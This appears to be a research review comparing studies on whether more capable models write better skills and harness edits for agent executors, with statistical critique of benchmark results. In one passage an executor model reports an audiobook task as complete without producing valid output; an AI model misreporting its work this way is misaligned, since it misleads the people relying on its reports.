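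Model-written skills could make the executor much worse at open-ended tasks. It planned trips correctly in 40 percent of cases on its own, but in only 3 to 17 percent with model-written skills, depending on the method. The human-written skill raised the figure to 60 percent, so written procedures can help with trip planning. Getting the executor to open a skill did not ensure better results. It used the skills from Skill Creator most often, 84 percent of the time, but on average these led to the lowest pass rate of the four methods.

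*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that points the other way. With skills written by models, agents reached a pass rate of 71.1 percent on SkillsBench, 40.5 points above the rate with no skill. The two models in the original study that started from the same level, 30.6 percent, reached only about 45 percent with the vetted skills. In the CoEvoSkills system, one session writes a skill and runs it, and a second session, which is given the output but not the skill, writes tests and explains the failures. When the skill passes those tests, the system runs SkillsBench's own hidden tests and tells the writer only whether it passed. The system can run the hidden tests up to five times per task, and it keeps the best version of the skill.

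That single bit of information matters because it comes from the real tests of the same task on which the skill will later be scored. Some of the gain would therefore appear even if the skills held nothing that applies elsewhere. The skills also helped six other models, by roughly 35 to 44 points, so they are not specific to the model that wrote them. But those gains were on the same tasks, and they don't show that the skills would help on new tasks, which is the help the agents in SkillEvolBench failed to get. The result does show that a model can write a very good procedure for a task if it learns whether it has succeeded.

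### Five guides for six executors

Huang and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons in May 2026, using benchmarks from five domains: simulated household chores (ALFWorld), spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench), software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), web search (SEAL-0) and calling software tools (BFCL-v4). Six models served as executors. Five also served as guides, but the sixth, Qwen3.5-9B, could not reliably follow the procedure for writing skills.

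The procedure has three stages, shown here with spreadsheets:

1. Experience. The executor attempts half of the spreadsheet tasks with no skill, and the system keeps the logs of its successes and failures.
2. Extraction. The guide reads the logs one at a time and notes what worked and what went wrong. It then merges these notes in small groups, removing duplicates and generalizing, until one set remains, and turns that set into a skill.
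3. Use. The same executor gets the skill in its prompt and attempts the other half of the tasks, which neither it nor the guide has seen.

Huang and colleagues tested five guides with six executors in five domains, which gave 150 guidance gains, and ran each test three times. For any one executor, all five guides worked from the same logs. The researchers kept the extraction software simple so that clever engineering would not compensate for a weak guide.

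They summarized the 150 gains with two averages, taken separately in each domain:

extraction efficacy of a guide = its mean guidance gain over the six executors

target evolvability of an executor = its mean guidance gain over the five guides

Extraction efficacy measures how good a model is at writing skills. GPT-5.4's skills raised spreadsheet scores by 1.67 points on average, which is its extraction efficacy on those tasks. Target evolvability measures how well a model benefits from skills when it is the executor. GPT-5.4's was 9.66 points, its average gain from the skills that the five guides wrote for it.

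Skills raised the score in about three quarters of the 150 pairings and lowered it in the rest, which is called negative transfer. The risk varied by domain, with lower scores in 13 percent of pairings on spreadsheets and software bugs and 47 percent on household chores. Many of these losses are only a point or two, and some will be due to chance. Still, losses occurred in every domain and with every guide.

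The spreadsheet results most clearly contradict the expectation that the model best at a task writes the best skills for it. Without a skill, GPT-5.4 had the highest score of any model, 37.2 percent, but it had the lowest extraction efficacy, 1.67 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that scored 25.0 percent, had the highest extraction efficacy, 5.86 points. GPT-5.4 gained 4.3 points from the skill it wrote from its own logs and 14.7 points from the skill Flash-Lite wrote from the same logs.

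That result could be specific to spreadsheets, so the table below compares all five domains. Each cell gives a guide's own score without a skill, then its extraction efficacy.

| Own score (%) / extraction efficacy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen3.5-35B | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 68.7 / −0.66 | 52.2 / +0.62 | 87.6 / +1.62 | 52.0 / +0.42 | 57.2 / +0.50 | 0.30 |
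| Spreadsheets | 37.2 / +1.67 | 29.3 / +3.22 | 35.8 / +4.11 | 25.0 / +5.86 | 23.8 / +3.33 | −0.50 |
| Software bugs | 68.4 / +2.45 | 59.7 / +2.51 | 66.5 / +1.62 | 55.5 / +3.11 | 52.9 / +0.91 | 0.10 |
| Web search | 51.2 / +3.77 | 45.3 / +4.85 | 56.0 / −0.12 | 14.9 / +2.95 | 40.6 / +0.08 | −0.20 |
| Tool calling | 51.7 / +3.10 | 53.5 / +4.25 | 51.8 / +1.87 | 41.2 / +3.38 | 57.6 / +1.84 | −0.40 |

The last column is Spearman's rank correlation, calculated from the published scores. It compares two orderings of the same items. A value of 1 means that the orderings match exactly, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 that they have little to do with each other. With *n* items, and *d* standing for the difference between an item's two ranks, the formula is:

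rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 ranks first by its own score and last by extraction efficacy, a rank difference (*d*) of 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks second on both (*d* = 0), GPT-5.4-mini third and fourth (*d* = 1), Flash-Lite fourth and first (*d* = 3), and Qwen3.5-35B fifth and third (*d* = 2). The squared differences sum to 16 + 0 + 1 + 9 + 4 = 30, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 30) ÷ 120, or −0.50.

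If better workers reliably wrote better skills, all five correlations should be close to 1. The highest is 0.30, three are negative, and the average is −0.14. But each correlation is based on only five items, too few to establish much. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, and only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is rare enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in a two-sided test, which counts both positive and negative correlations. Even a correlation of 0.9 would not be significant. The ranks also depend on tiny differences, such as on household chores, where three of the guides are within 0.2 points of each other.

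The average correlation is fragile, because adding one weak model changes it from slightly negative to modestly positive. Qwen3.5-9B could not write skills at all, and its own scores are low. If we count it as a sixth guide and rank it last for extraction efficacy in every domain, the five correlations become 0.60, 0.14, 0.49, 0.14 and −0.03, and their average rises from −0.14 to 0.27. Among the five models that could both do the tasks and write skills, the data are hard to reconcile with a strong link between the two abilities. They are consistent with a weak link in either direction, or with a threshold below which a model cannot write skills and above which extra capability hardly matters. The Gemini models in SkillLearnBench followed much the same pattern.

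Averaged over the domains, the two small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each added about 3.1 points, while the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro added 2.1 and 1.8. The correlations do not show this difference. Two pairs are not many, but the smaller model added more in both, and the models in each pair come from the same company and generation.

The differences between guides are probably not just due to luck. Huang and colleagues rewrote the same skill as a numbered list, a bulleted list, a checklist and plain prose, and the format made no detectable difference to any executor. Changing the guide made a clear difference to five of the six executors. So the choice of guide matters, but a guide's own score on the tasks is a poor way to choose one.

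The logs used to write a skill also matter. Huang and colleagues gave all six executors two spreadsheet skills written by GPT-5.4-mini, one from GPT-5.4's logs and the other from Qwen3.5-9B's. The skill based on the stronger model's logs improved every executor's score, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. The other skill helped some executors but lowered GPT-5.4's score by two points. In a separate test, skills based only on failed attempts were consistently the worst, though the best mix of successes and failures varied. The best mix for household chores was mostly failures, perhaps because failed attempts show which actions the simulation forbids. A company with a fixed budget might therefore do better paying for a strong model's logs than paying for a strong model to write the skills, although the study didn't test this tradeoff directly.

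### Choosing a skill by reading it

All of these comparisons needed thousands of agent runs. Having a capable model read two skills and pick the better one would take far less compute. Huang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 as the judge. It read two skills for the same executor and domain, without seeing any results, and chose the one it expected to work better. Over 151 pairs, excluding near-ties, it was right 46.4 percent of the time, slightly below chance.

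When the two skills differed by at least 5 points in measured gain, which should have made the choice easiest, the judge was right only 15.8 percent of the time. That group may have been small, since 3 right out of 19 gives this figure, but random guessing would rarely do that badly even then. Something in the worse skills probably appealed to the judge. In one spreadsheet example, the better skill warned that some programs do not evaluate formulas and told the executor to compute the values beforehand. The worse one offered general advice, such as to "resolve the contract before coding". General advice tends to read well, but it would not keep an executor from leaving a formula uncomputed.

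Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the judge. They showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills, told it which skill in each pair had done better, and had it describe the differences. It condensed these into seven criteria, three of which predicted results: whether a skill explains specific ways of failing, whether it gives specific actions, and whether it lists risky actions to avoid. Given these three criteria, the judge picked the better skill 73.8 percent of the time.

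That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the judge was tested on the same pairs that the criteria came from. New skills provide better evidence. When the researchers added the three criteria to the guides' instructions, the resulting skills beat the originals in all nine combinations tried, by 1.55 points on average. Giving the guides a list of generic virtues instead, such as clarity, completeness and tone, lowered the average by 0.59 points.

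A gain of 1.55 points is small, but the best and worst of the five guides differ by only 1.8 points on average across the five domains, so telling a guide what to write about may help nearly as much as replacing the worst guide with the best. The evidence is limited because the new skills were for the same kinds of tasks that the criteria came from.

Newer models may be better judges, but the skill-judging test includes no model released after GPT-5.4, which dates from March 2026. The closest test uses research proposals, which, like skills, are plans for someone else to carry out. In *TASTE*, published in August, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, and experienced researchers had scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test keeps 92 pairs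 on which the researchers felt confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77 percent of the time.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest, agreeing 60 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Almost every model tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Each model's score is based on 92 pairs and is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the scores don't reliably rank the models. They also provide little evidence that models that perform better as agents are better at judging proposals.

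The answer key in TASTE is the opinion of researchers, while Huang and colleagues measured which skill worked. Nobody carried out the TASTE proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could have been right. A commenter on LessWrong also objected that neither side had a fair chance. By their estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. The objection seems reasonable, and more effort might raise the score. But a company that screens skills by reading them will probably work about as quickly.

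Fable 5 scored higher, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs whose two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. That resembles the mistake with skills, where the judge may also have rewarded a text for looking like a good answer.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split between choosing a question and planning the work. It compared new models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions.

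Models look much stronger when they receive the results of their instructions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) kept the executor fixed, as Zhong and colleagues did, and changed the guide. A model designs a machine learning experiment, the same coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model designs the next one. Sherburn measured how much computing each model needed to match the best human expert on eight problems. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the expert (a ratio of 2.3, 95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among the leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

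With the executor held constant, newer guides in TasteVal improved quickly. Measured by final score, however, the leading models' performance doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. A researcher in TasteVal can also recover from a bad idea in the next round, whereas the guide in Huang and colleagues' study writes its skill once and gets no feedback on how the executor used it.

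## Seven models updating the same agents' instructions

In an experiment that Lin and colleagues reported in May 2026, the guides do learn how their guidance worked. Seven models each edit the instructions of several working agents, the executors, after every batch of tasks. This is the most direct test so far of whether a more capable model writes better guidance. Lin and colleagues conclude that a guide's capability hardly matters and that moderately capable executors gain the most. Their scores fit the first conclusion on two of the three benchmarks, but on the third the more capable guides seem to do better.

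### The loop and the two measures

Each run alternates between working and editing:

1. The executor attempts a batch of tasks with the harness as it stands.
2. The system saves a record of every attempt, with the log, the output, the score and the grader's feedback.
3. The guide reads the records and edits the files it is allowed to change. The executor then starts the next batch with the edited harness.

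Write H(t) for the harness after round *t*, and D(t) for the records of that round. Then:

H(t) = H(t−1) + the guide's edits, given H(t−1) and D(t)

Every guide gets the same prompt, which asks for short, reusable changes rather than fixes for a single task. On SWE-bench Verified (500 software bugs) and SkillsBench (86 tasks, run here without their vetted skills), guides can edit only the agent's skills. On MCP-Atlas, they can also rewrite the agent's standing prompt and add notes to its memory. MCP-Atlas has 500 requests that each take three to six calls to online tools, and an attempt passes only if the answer contains every required fact.

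The guide sees the result of a task only after the score is final, so it can't raise that score by writing down the answer. But the paper's formulas define a gain as the executor's score with the finished harness, while the reported scores are averages taken as the harness is still being built. The first batch always runs on the starting harness, so all guides tie on it by design, and a guide that writes an excellent skill near the end gets almost no credit for it. Both effects push the guides' scores closer together.

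After the first round, the guides also receive different logs, because each guide's edits change what the executor does next. This is realistic, but it makes the comparison less controlled.

Lin and colleagues summarize the guidance gains in two ways:

updating gain of a guide = mean of its guidance gains over three executors

benefit of an executor = largest of its guidance gains over three guides

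The same three models serve as executors and guides: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. As a guide on SWE-bench Verified, for example, Opus 4.6 raised its own score by 2.2 points, Sonnet 4.6's by 2.8 and Qwen3-235B's by 17.3, so its updating gain is the average of these, 7.4.

### Seven guides

| Updating gain (points) | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
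|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Best minus worst | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The best and worst guides are never more than 3.1 points apart, and their order changes with the benchmark. Qwen3-235B comes first on SWE-bench Verified and last on MCP-Atlas. On SkillsBench the smallest guide, Qwen3.5-9B, beats Opus 4.6 by 3.8 points to 2.3. Qwen3.5-9B could not reliably follow Huang and colleagues' procedure for writing skills, so whether a small model can supply guidance at all may depend on how a study asks for it. It is also newer than the two larger Qwen models, and Lin and colleagues give no base score for it, so it isn't necessarily the weakest guide despite being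 the smallest.

The SkillsBench result depends on very few tasks. Each guide had 258 attempts across the three executors. Qwen3.5-9B's skills led to ten more passes than the runs without guidance, and Opus 4.6's led to six more. Six of Qwen3.5-9B's ten extra passes came from one executor, Sonnet 4.6. With Opus 4.6 as the executor, Qwen3.5-9B was the worst of the seven guides.

Repeating each run more often would reduce the effect of chance on these scores. The appendix describes SkillsBench scores as averages over five trials per task, but all 36 published SkillsBench pass rates correspond to whole numbers of the 86 tasks. A single trial would produce that pattern, while most averages over five trials would fall between whole numbers of tasks. The paper mentions no repeats for the other two benchmarks and prints no error bars.

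Other researchers have measured the missing noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the same agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times each, with nothing changed between runs. The standard deviation of a single run's score was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and about 1.3 on average. Suppose that figure, *s*, also holds for the executors here. An updating gain averages three runs, so its noise is *s* ÷ √3, and among seven equally good guides the best and worst would differ by luck alone by about:

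2.7 × *s* ÷ √3 = 2.7 × 1.3 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 2.0 points

The actual gap was 2.3. So on software bugs the results look much as they would if all seven guides were equally good.

The results would also look much like this if the guides differed a little. On the same assumption, the 95 percent interval around the difference between any two guides is about 2 points either way, counting only noise in the scoring. A guide might also write quite different skills on a second try. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, repeated the entire process, edits included, in 1,030 runs of seven methods for improving agents. The typical standard deviation of a single run was between 1.7 and 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark. Noise of that size would widen the interval to about 3 to 7 points either way. Their experiments used one model in every role, so they don't compare guides, but they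 show that a 3-point gap is hard to detect without many repeats.

Failing to find a difference between guides does not show that they are equal. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that to show equivalence, a researcher has to name the smallest difference that would matter and then show that the true difference is smaller. Lin and colleagues did not do this. A difference of 3 points would matter here, since no guide's updating gain exceeds 3.8 points on MCP-Atlas or SkillsBench. The reported difference of "at most 3.1 points" is small next to a pass rate of 60 percent, but on MCP-Atlas it separates a guide that improves results from one that barely does.

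The scores on that benchmark suggest that stronger guides do have an advantage. Lin and colleagues tested three of the guides with six executors, and the table below shows the gains on MCP-Atlas.

| Guidance gain on MCP-Atlas (points), by executor | Guide: Opus 4.6 | Guide: Sonnet 4.6 | Guide: Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +1.0 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.3 | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +7.0 | +4.0 | +1.1 |
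| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3.6 | +0.4 | −1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3.2 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3.4 | +3.6 | +0.6 |
| Mean | +3.8 | +2.1 | +0.1 |

On MCP-Atlas, the guides rank exactly in order of their own ability on the benchmark for five of the six executors, and for the sixth the top two are only 0.2 points apart. If the guides were equally good, an ordering this consistent would occur about once in 1,500 tries. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests because MCP-Atlas is the most favorable of three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the same three guides average 6.1, 6.7 and 7.4 points, and the weakest guide has the highest average, mostly because of one executor, GPT-OSS-120B. Even so, "flat" does not accurately describe the MCP-Atlas results.

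One possible reason is that guides had more to edit there. A strong guide may have little room to do better than a weak one when it can edit only a skill file, and more room when it can edit a standing prompt, a memory and a set of skills. That would fit the much wider spread in *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where nine models that rewrote harness code gained between 6.2 and 16.6 points. But the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

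On SWE-bench Verified, most of every guide's gain comes from a single executor. Qwen3-235B gained at least 14.3 points whichever model wrote its skills, while Opus 4.6 gained at most 3.6 and Sonnet 4.6 at most 2.8. Perhaps Qwen3-235B was making a conspicuous mistake that any of the seven models could find in the logs, especially since they also had the grader's feedback. If so, the results show that small models can correct conspicuous mistakes, but provide little evidence about subtle ones.

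### The same procedure from a small and a large model

To explain why a small guide can do as well as a larger one, Lin and colleagues examine one SkillsBench task, flink-query. The executor has to write a program for Apache Flink, a system that processes streams of events, to count how often each computing job was submitted within a session. Without a skill, Opus 4.6 did not filter for the events that mark a job as finished, and scored 0.67. It scored 1.0 with a skill written by either Qwen3.5-9B or Opus 4.6.

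The two skills prescribe the same five steps: filter the submission events, filter the finish events, count each submission separately, output the job's identifier with its count, and close a session after a gap of ten minutes. They differ only in how to program the last step. Opus 4.6's skill specifies a particular Flink component, while Qwen3.5-9B's has the executor group the events by hand.

It's a clear example of two guides reaching the same content, but it is an odd fit for the experiment. The steps name this task's own event types and its ten-minute gap, which a guide could hardly have learned from the other 85 tasks. Both guides had probably seen an earlier attempt at flink-query itself. Noting down the fix for a failure one has just read about is easier than writing a procedure for tasks one hasn't seen, and that easier job is where a small model would be expected to keep up. (The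 score of 0.67 is puzzling too, because neither a single pass-or-fail trial nor an average of five can produce it.)

### Where to spend the money

Lin and colleagues advise builders to spend on the executor rather than the guide. They compared Qwen3-235B, the weakest of the three main executors, with its best guide against Opus 4.6, the strongest, with its worst guide. Opus 4.6 still won by between 18.6 and 35.2 points.

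A buyer seldom faces that choice. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 are much closer, with unguided scores only 1.0 point apart on SWE-bench Verified and 1.2 on SkillsBench. Sonnet's score varied by 2.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.3 on SkillsBench, depending on which model wrote its skills. Much of that variation will be chance. The advice still holds for executors that are far apart, but the data don't support it for executors with similar scores, except on MCP-Atlas, where Opus leads by 7 points.

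In 12 of the 90 combinations of guide, executor and benchmark, the executor ended with a lower score than it had without guidance, though never by more than 2.3 points. Haiku 4.5 scored a point lower on SWE-bench Verified with skills written by Opus 4.6, one of the strongest guides, but that difference is well within the noise.

### Six executors

The table below gives each executor's base score, then its benefit as Lin and colleagues define it. The number in brackets is the mean of the same three gains, calculated from the published scores.

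| Base score (%), then benefit (mean gain) in points | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6, +4.4 (+4.3) | 3.6, +1.0 (+0.2) | 0.0, +5.8 (+4.3) |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7, +19.3 (+17.9) | 25.0, +4.3 (+1.6) | 4.7, +1.1 (−0.4) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2, +15.8 (+12.7) | 28.0, +7.0 (+4.0) | 0.0, +7.0 (+6.2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0, +2.4 (+0.3) | 42.4, +3.6 (+0.9) | 5.8, +15.1 (+12.4) |
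| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2, +2.8 (+2.7) | 54.0, +3.2 (+2.7) | 24.4, +3.5 (+0.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2, +2.6 (+2.4) | 61.0, +3.6 (+2.5) | 25.6, +5.8 (+4.6) |

On SWE-bench Verified, the benefit is small for the weakest model, large for two models in the middle and small again for the three strongest. Lin and colleagues find a similar but less pronounced pattern on MCP-Atlas. They attribute the smaller benefit for strong models to having little room to improve, and the small benefit for weak models to using the harness poorly.

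The hump on SWE-bench Verified is real. Gains of 13 to 18 points are far outside the noise, and the hump also appears in normalized gain, where Qwen3-235B closes 24 percent of its headroom and Opus 4.6 closes 10 percent. But the evidence for it comes from only two models, both open and with base scores in the twenties.

The MCP-Atlas result is less convincing, partly because the benefit is defined as the largest of an executor's three gains. If the gains differ only by chance, the largest is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Haiku 4.5's gains were −1.0, +2.4 and −0.6, which average about 0.3, but its reported benefit is 2.4. On MCP-Atlas, using the mean instead of the maximum puts Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 ahead of Qwen3-235B and Haiku 4.5, and leaves GPT-OSS-120B as the only model in the middle that stands out.

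A ceiling effect doesn't explain much on that benchmark either. Opus 4.6 fails 39 percent of the MCP-Atlas tasks without guidance, and guidance closes 9.2 percent of that gap. For GPT-OSS-120B, which supposedly benefits most, guidance closes 9.7 percent of its gap. By this measure the two models benefit about equally, and the only part of the pattern left is that the weakest model gains very little.

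The SkillsBench results contradict even that, because Qwen3-32B, which passed no tasks without guidance, gained 5.8 points, the same as Opus 4.6. GPT-OSS-120B also started from zero and gained 7.0, while Qwen3-235B started from 4.7 percent and gained 1.1. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that results vary more at such low base scores, and they base their conclusion on the other two benchmarks. That is reasonable, but they state in their summary, without qualification, that weak models benefit little.

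A further problem is that the base score enters the calculation twice, once as the measure of capability and once as the number subtracted to get the gain. If an executor has an unlucky run without guidance, it looks both weaker and more improvable than it is. Statisticians call this mathematical coupling. Suppose that several executors are equally capable and guidance does nothing. Call the first score *x* and the second *y*, each with independent noise of variance σ². The covariance of *x* with the gain *y* − *x* is then −σ², the variance of the gain is 2σ², and the correlation is:

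−σ² ÷ (σ × √2σ) ≈ −0.71

So a strong negative relation appears even when there is no real one. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* gives a medical example. Drugs for high blood pressure seemed to work best in the patients with the highest readings, but the link disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

Coupling can't have produced the hump on SWE-bench Verified, because a point or two of noise is small compared with the range of base scores, from 3.6 to 74.2 percent. It matters for executors with similar base scores, such as the four on SkillsBench that score below 6 percent. The shared baseline is a problem even for a single executor. All seven guides improved Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, by 2.3 points on average, but these gains aren't independent evidence because they all subtract the same unguided score. If that score was 1.3 points too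 low by chance, the error accounts for more than half of the average improvement.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) offers some outside support for the idea that strong executors gain less. It reports that Meta-Harness, a system in which a model rewrites harness code, helped Haiku 4.5 more than Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. However, Lin and colleagues found no such difference between these two models on software bugs.

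### Loading a skill and following it

Lin and colleagues used SkillsBench to find out why weak executors make poor use of skills. They counted how often each executor loaded at least one skill. For the runs in which it did, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the skill into a checklist, usually of three to eight instructions, and judged from the log whether the executor had followed them. The researchers hid the executors' names from Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the executors.

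| SkillsBench | Runs with a skill loaded | Of those, followed the skill | Of those, passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25.1% | 14.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.6% | 44.2% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.4% | 60.0% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.1% | 35.0% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.9% | 73.0% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.7% | 75.7% | 17.7% |

Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only a quarter of its runs. In the threejs task, it picked the right skill but put the request to load it in the same message as its analysis and plan. The harness accepted only one action per message and rejected the entire message, so the model continued without the skill. A harness that accepted the combined message would have avoided this failure without any change to the model or the guidance.

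In another task, which was to turn essays into an audiobook, Qwen3-32B did load the skill, which listed several text-to-speech methods to try in order. The first method failed because of a missing file. The model never tried the others, and by its tenth turn it had reported the task as complete without producing valid output.

A second set of judgments measured how closely three executors followed a skill during a run, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-32B fell from 0.52 just after loading the skill to 0.22 midway and 0.13 at the end. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.67 to 0.48 and then 0.43, while Opus 4.6 fell only from 0.89 to 0.79 and ended at 0.80. The weak model mostly stopped following the skill over a long task, rather than misreading it at the start.

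These are plausible ways for guidance to fail, and they would affect skills from any guide. But they don't explain the benefits on the benchmark where Lin and colleagues measured them. Opus 4.6 followed its skills five times as often as Qwen3-32B did, yet the two benefited equally. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as reliably as Opus 4.6 but benefited the least.

The pass rates in the last column don't match the benchmark scores either. With a 17.7 percent pass rate on runs in which it loaded a skill, Opus 4.6 would have a total of at most 21.2 percent, even if it passed all of the few runs in which it didn't load one. Its published scores with guidance range from 26.7 to 31.4 percent. The two sets of figures must come from different runs or use different definitions of a pass, so readers can't work out how much of an executor's gain came from the skills it loaded.

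*Evo-Harness* (2026), a follow-up with several of the same authors, again swapped guides and executors, but on SWE-bench Lite, another set of software bugs. Skills from a different model could help an executor as much as its own, or more, if the executor was capable enough to apply them and adapt them to the task.

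## Models that rewrite an agent's software: HarnessOpt-Bench

In Lin and colleagues' study, the guides mostly edited skill files, and the choice of guide model made little difference on two of three benchmarks. The choice matters much more when the guide can rewrite the whole harness. In HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues at Scale AI had five models do this. The best guide's harnesses scored between 12 and 26 percentage points higher on average than the worst guide's, depending on the task. This is the strongest evidence so far that a more capable model writes better guidance, although the size of the advantage depends heavily on how good the original harness was.

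### How a run works

In each run, the guide works inside a coding harness, such as Claude Code, and edits the harness of another agent, whose executor stays fixed.

1. The guide receives the code of the starting harness and can change nearly all of it, including prompts, tools, memory and control flow. It cannot change the executor, the tasks or the grader.
2. It tests its versions on two sets of tasks. For the development tasks it can see every result and log, but for the validation tasks it sees only the overall score.
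3. On each set it can request up to 100 evaluations, and the total number of attempts can be at most four times the number of tasks in the set.
4. It submits one version, which the system runs three times on hidden test tasks.

The result is a normalized gain, written as a fraction of 1. On OfficeQA, which asks questions about a collection of business documents, the starting harness was a program of about 130 lines with three tools. The executor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 34.1 percent with it. Claude Opus 5's best average there was a normalized gain of 0.67, which corresponds to a score of about 78.3 percent:

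normalized gain = (78.3 − 34.1) ÷ (100 − 34.1) = 44.2 ÷ 65.9 ≈ 0.67

The starting harness was deliberately basic, which makes that result less impressive. Ursekar and colleagues also ran five existing harnesses without changes, and the best scored 73.4 percent on OfficeQA, a normalized gain of 0.60. Opus 5's harnesses matched or beat the best existing one on OfficeQA and on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions about a fixed collection of documents. They fell short on GAIA, a set of multi-step questions for general assistants, and on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Opus 5's best average on Terminal-Bench corresponds to about 45 percent, while an existing harness scored 60.7 percent.

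One BrowseComp-Plus question shows what such an edit can do. The executor has to find the title of a 1980s television episode in which the hero helps catch a smuggler with diplomatic immunity. The starting harness's search tool returned only the first 512 words of each document, and the title appeared deep inside a fan blog that began with a different production. The executor saw the blog in its results dozens of times but never opened it, ran out of turns, and guessed "The Illusionist". Opus 5 changed the search tool so that each result also included the passage that best matched the query, and the executor then answered correctly, "Illusion", in all three attempts. The same edit changed the prompt and other parts of the search, so the added passage may not be the only reason for the improvement. A skill file could have told the executor to open more documents, but the new tool made that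 unnecessary.

### Five guides on four tasks

The guides were Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI, and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. Each worked in three coding harnesses: OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent, and its own developer's harness. Every combination was run three times, for a total of 180 runs, up from 111 in the version that Ursekar and colleagues released in August 2026.

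The gains below are averages over the three coding harnesses, calculated from the published scores. The last column is each guide's average rank among the five guides in the two shared harnesses, where 1 is best.

| Normalized gain | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 2.75 |
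| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 3.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 3.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 4.88 |

To see which differences were larger than chance would explain, Ursekar and colleagues resampled the three runs of each combination 50,000 times and recalculated the ranks. They could distinguish seven of the ten pairs of guides. They could tell that Opus 5 ranked first and Terra last, but could not order the three models in between. Sonnet 5, one of those three, came second in OpenCode and fourth in mini-SWE-agent.

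With only three runs, resampling makes the interval around the mean about 18 percent too narrow, so a pair that barely passed the test might not pass with more runs. Opus 5's lead is better supported because it came first in seven of the eight combinations of task and shared harness. If all five guides were equally good, one of them would do that well only about once in 2,400 tries.

The order also fits general capability, as far as so small a group can show. On a broad index of model capability, Opus 5 scores 61, Sol 59 and Kimi K3 57 (Artificial Analysis, *Opus 5*, 2026), and Terra scores 55 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost*, 2026). Opus 5 was also the best guide and Terra the worst, while Sol and Kimi K3 are among the three guides that Ursekar and colleagues could not order.

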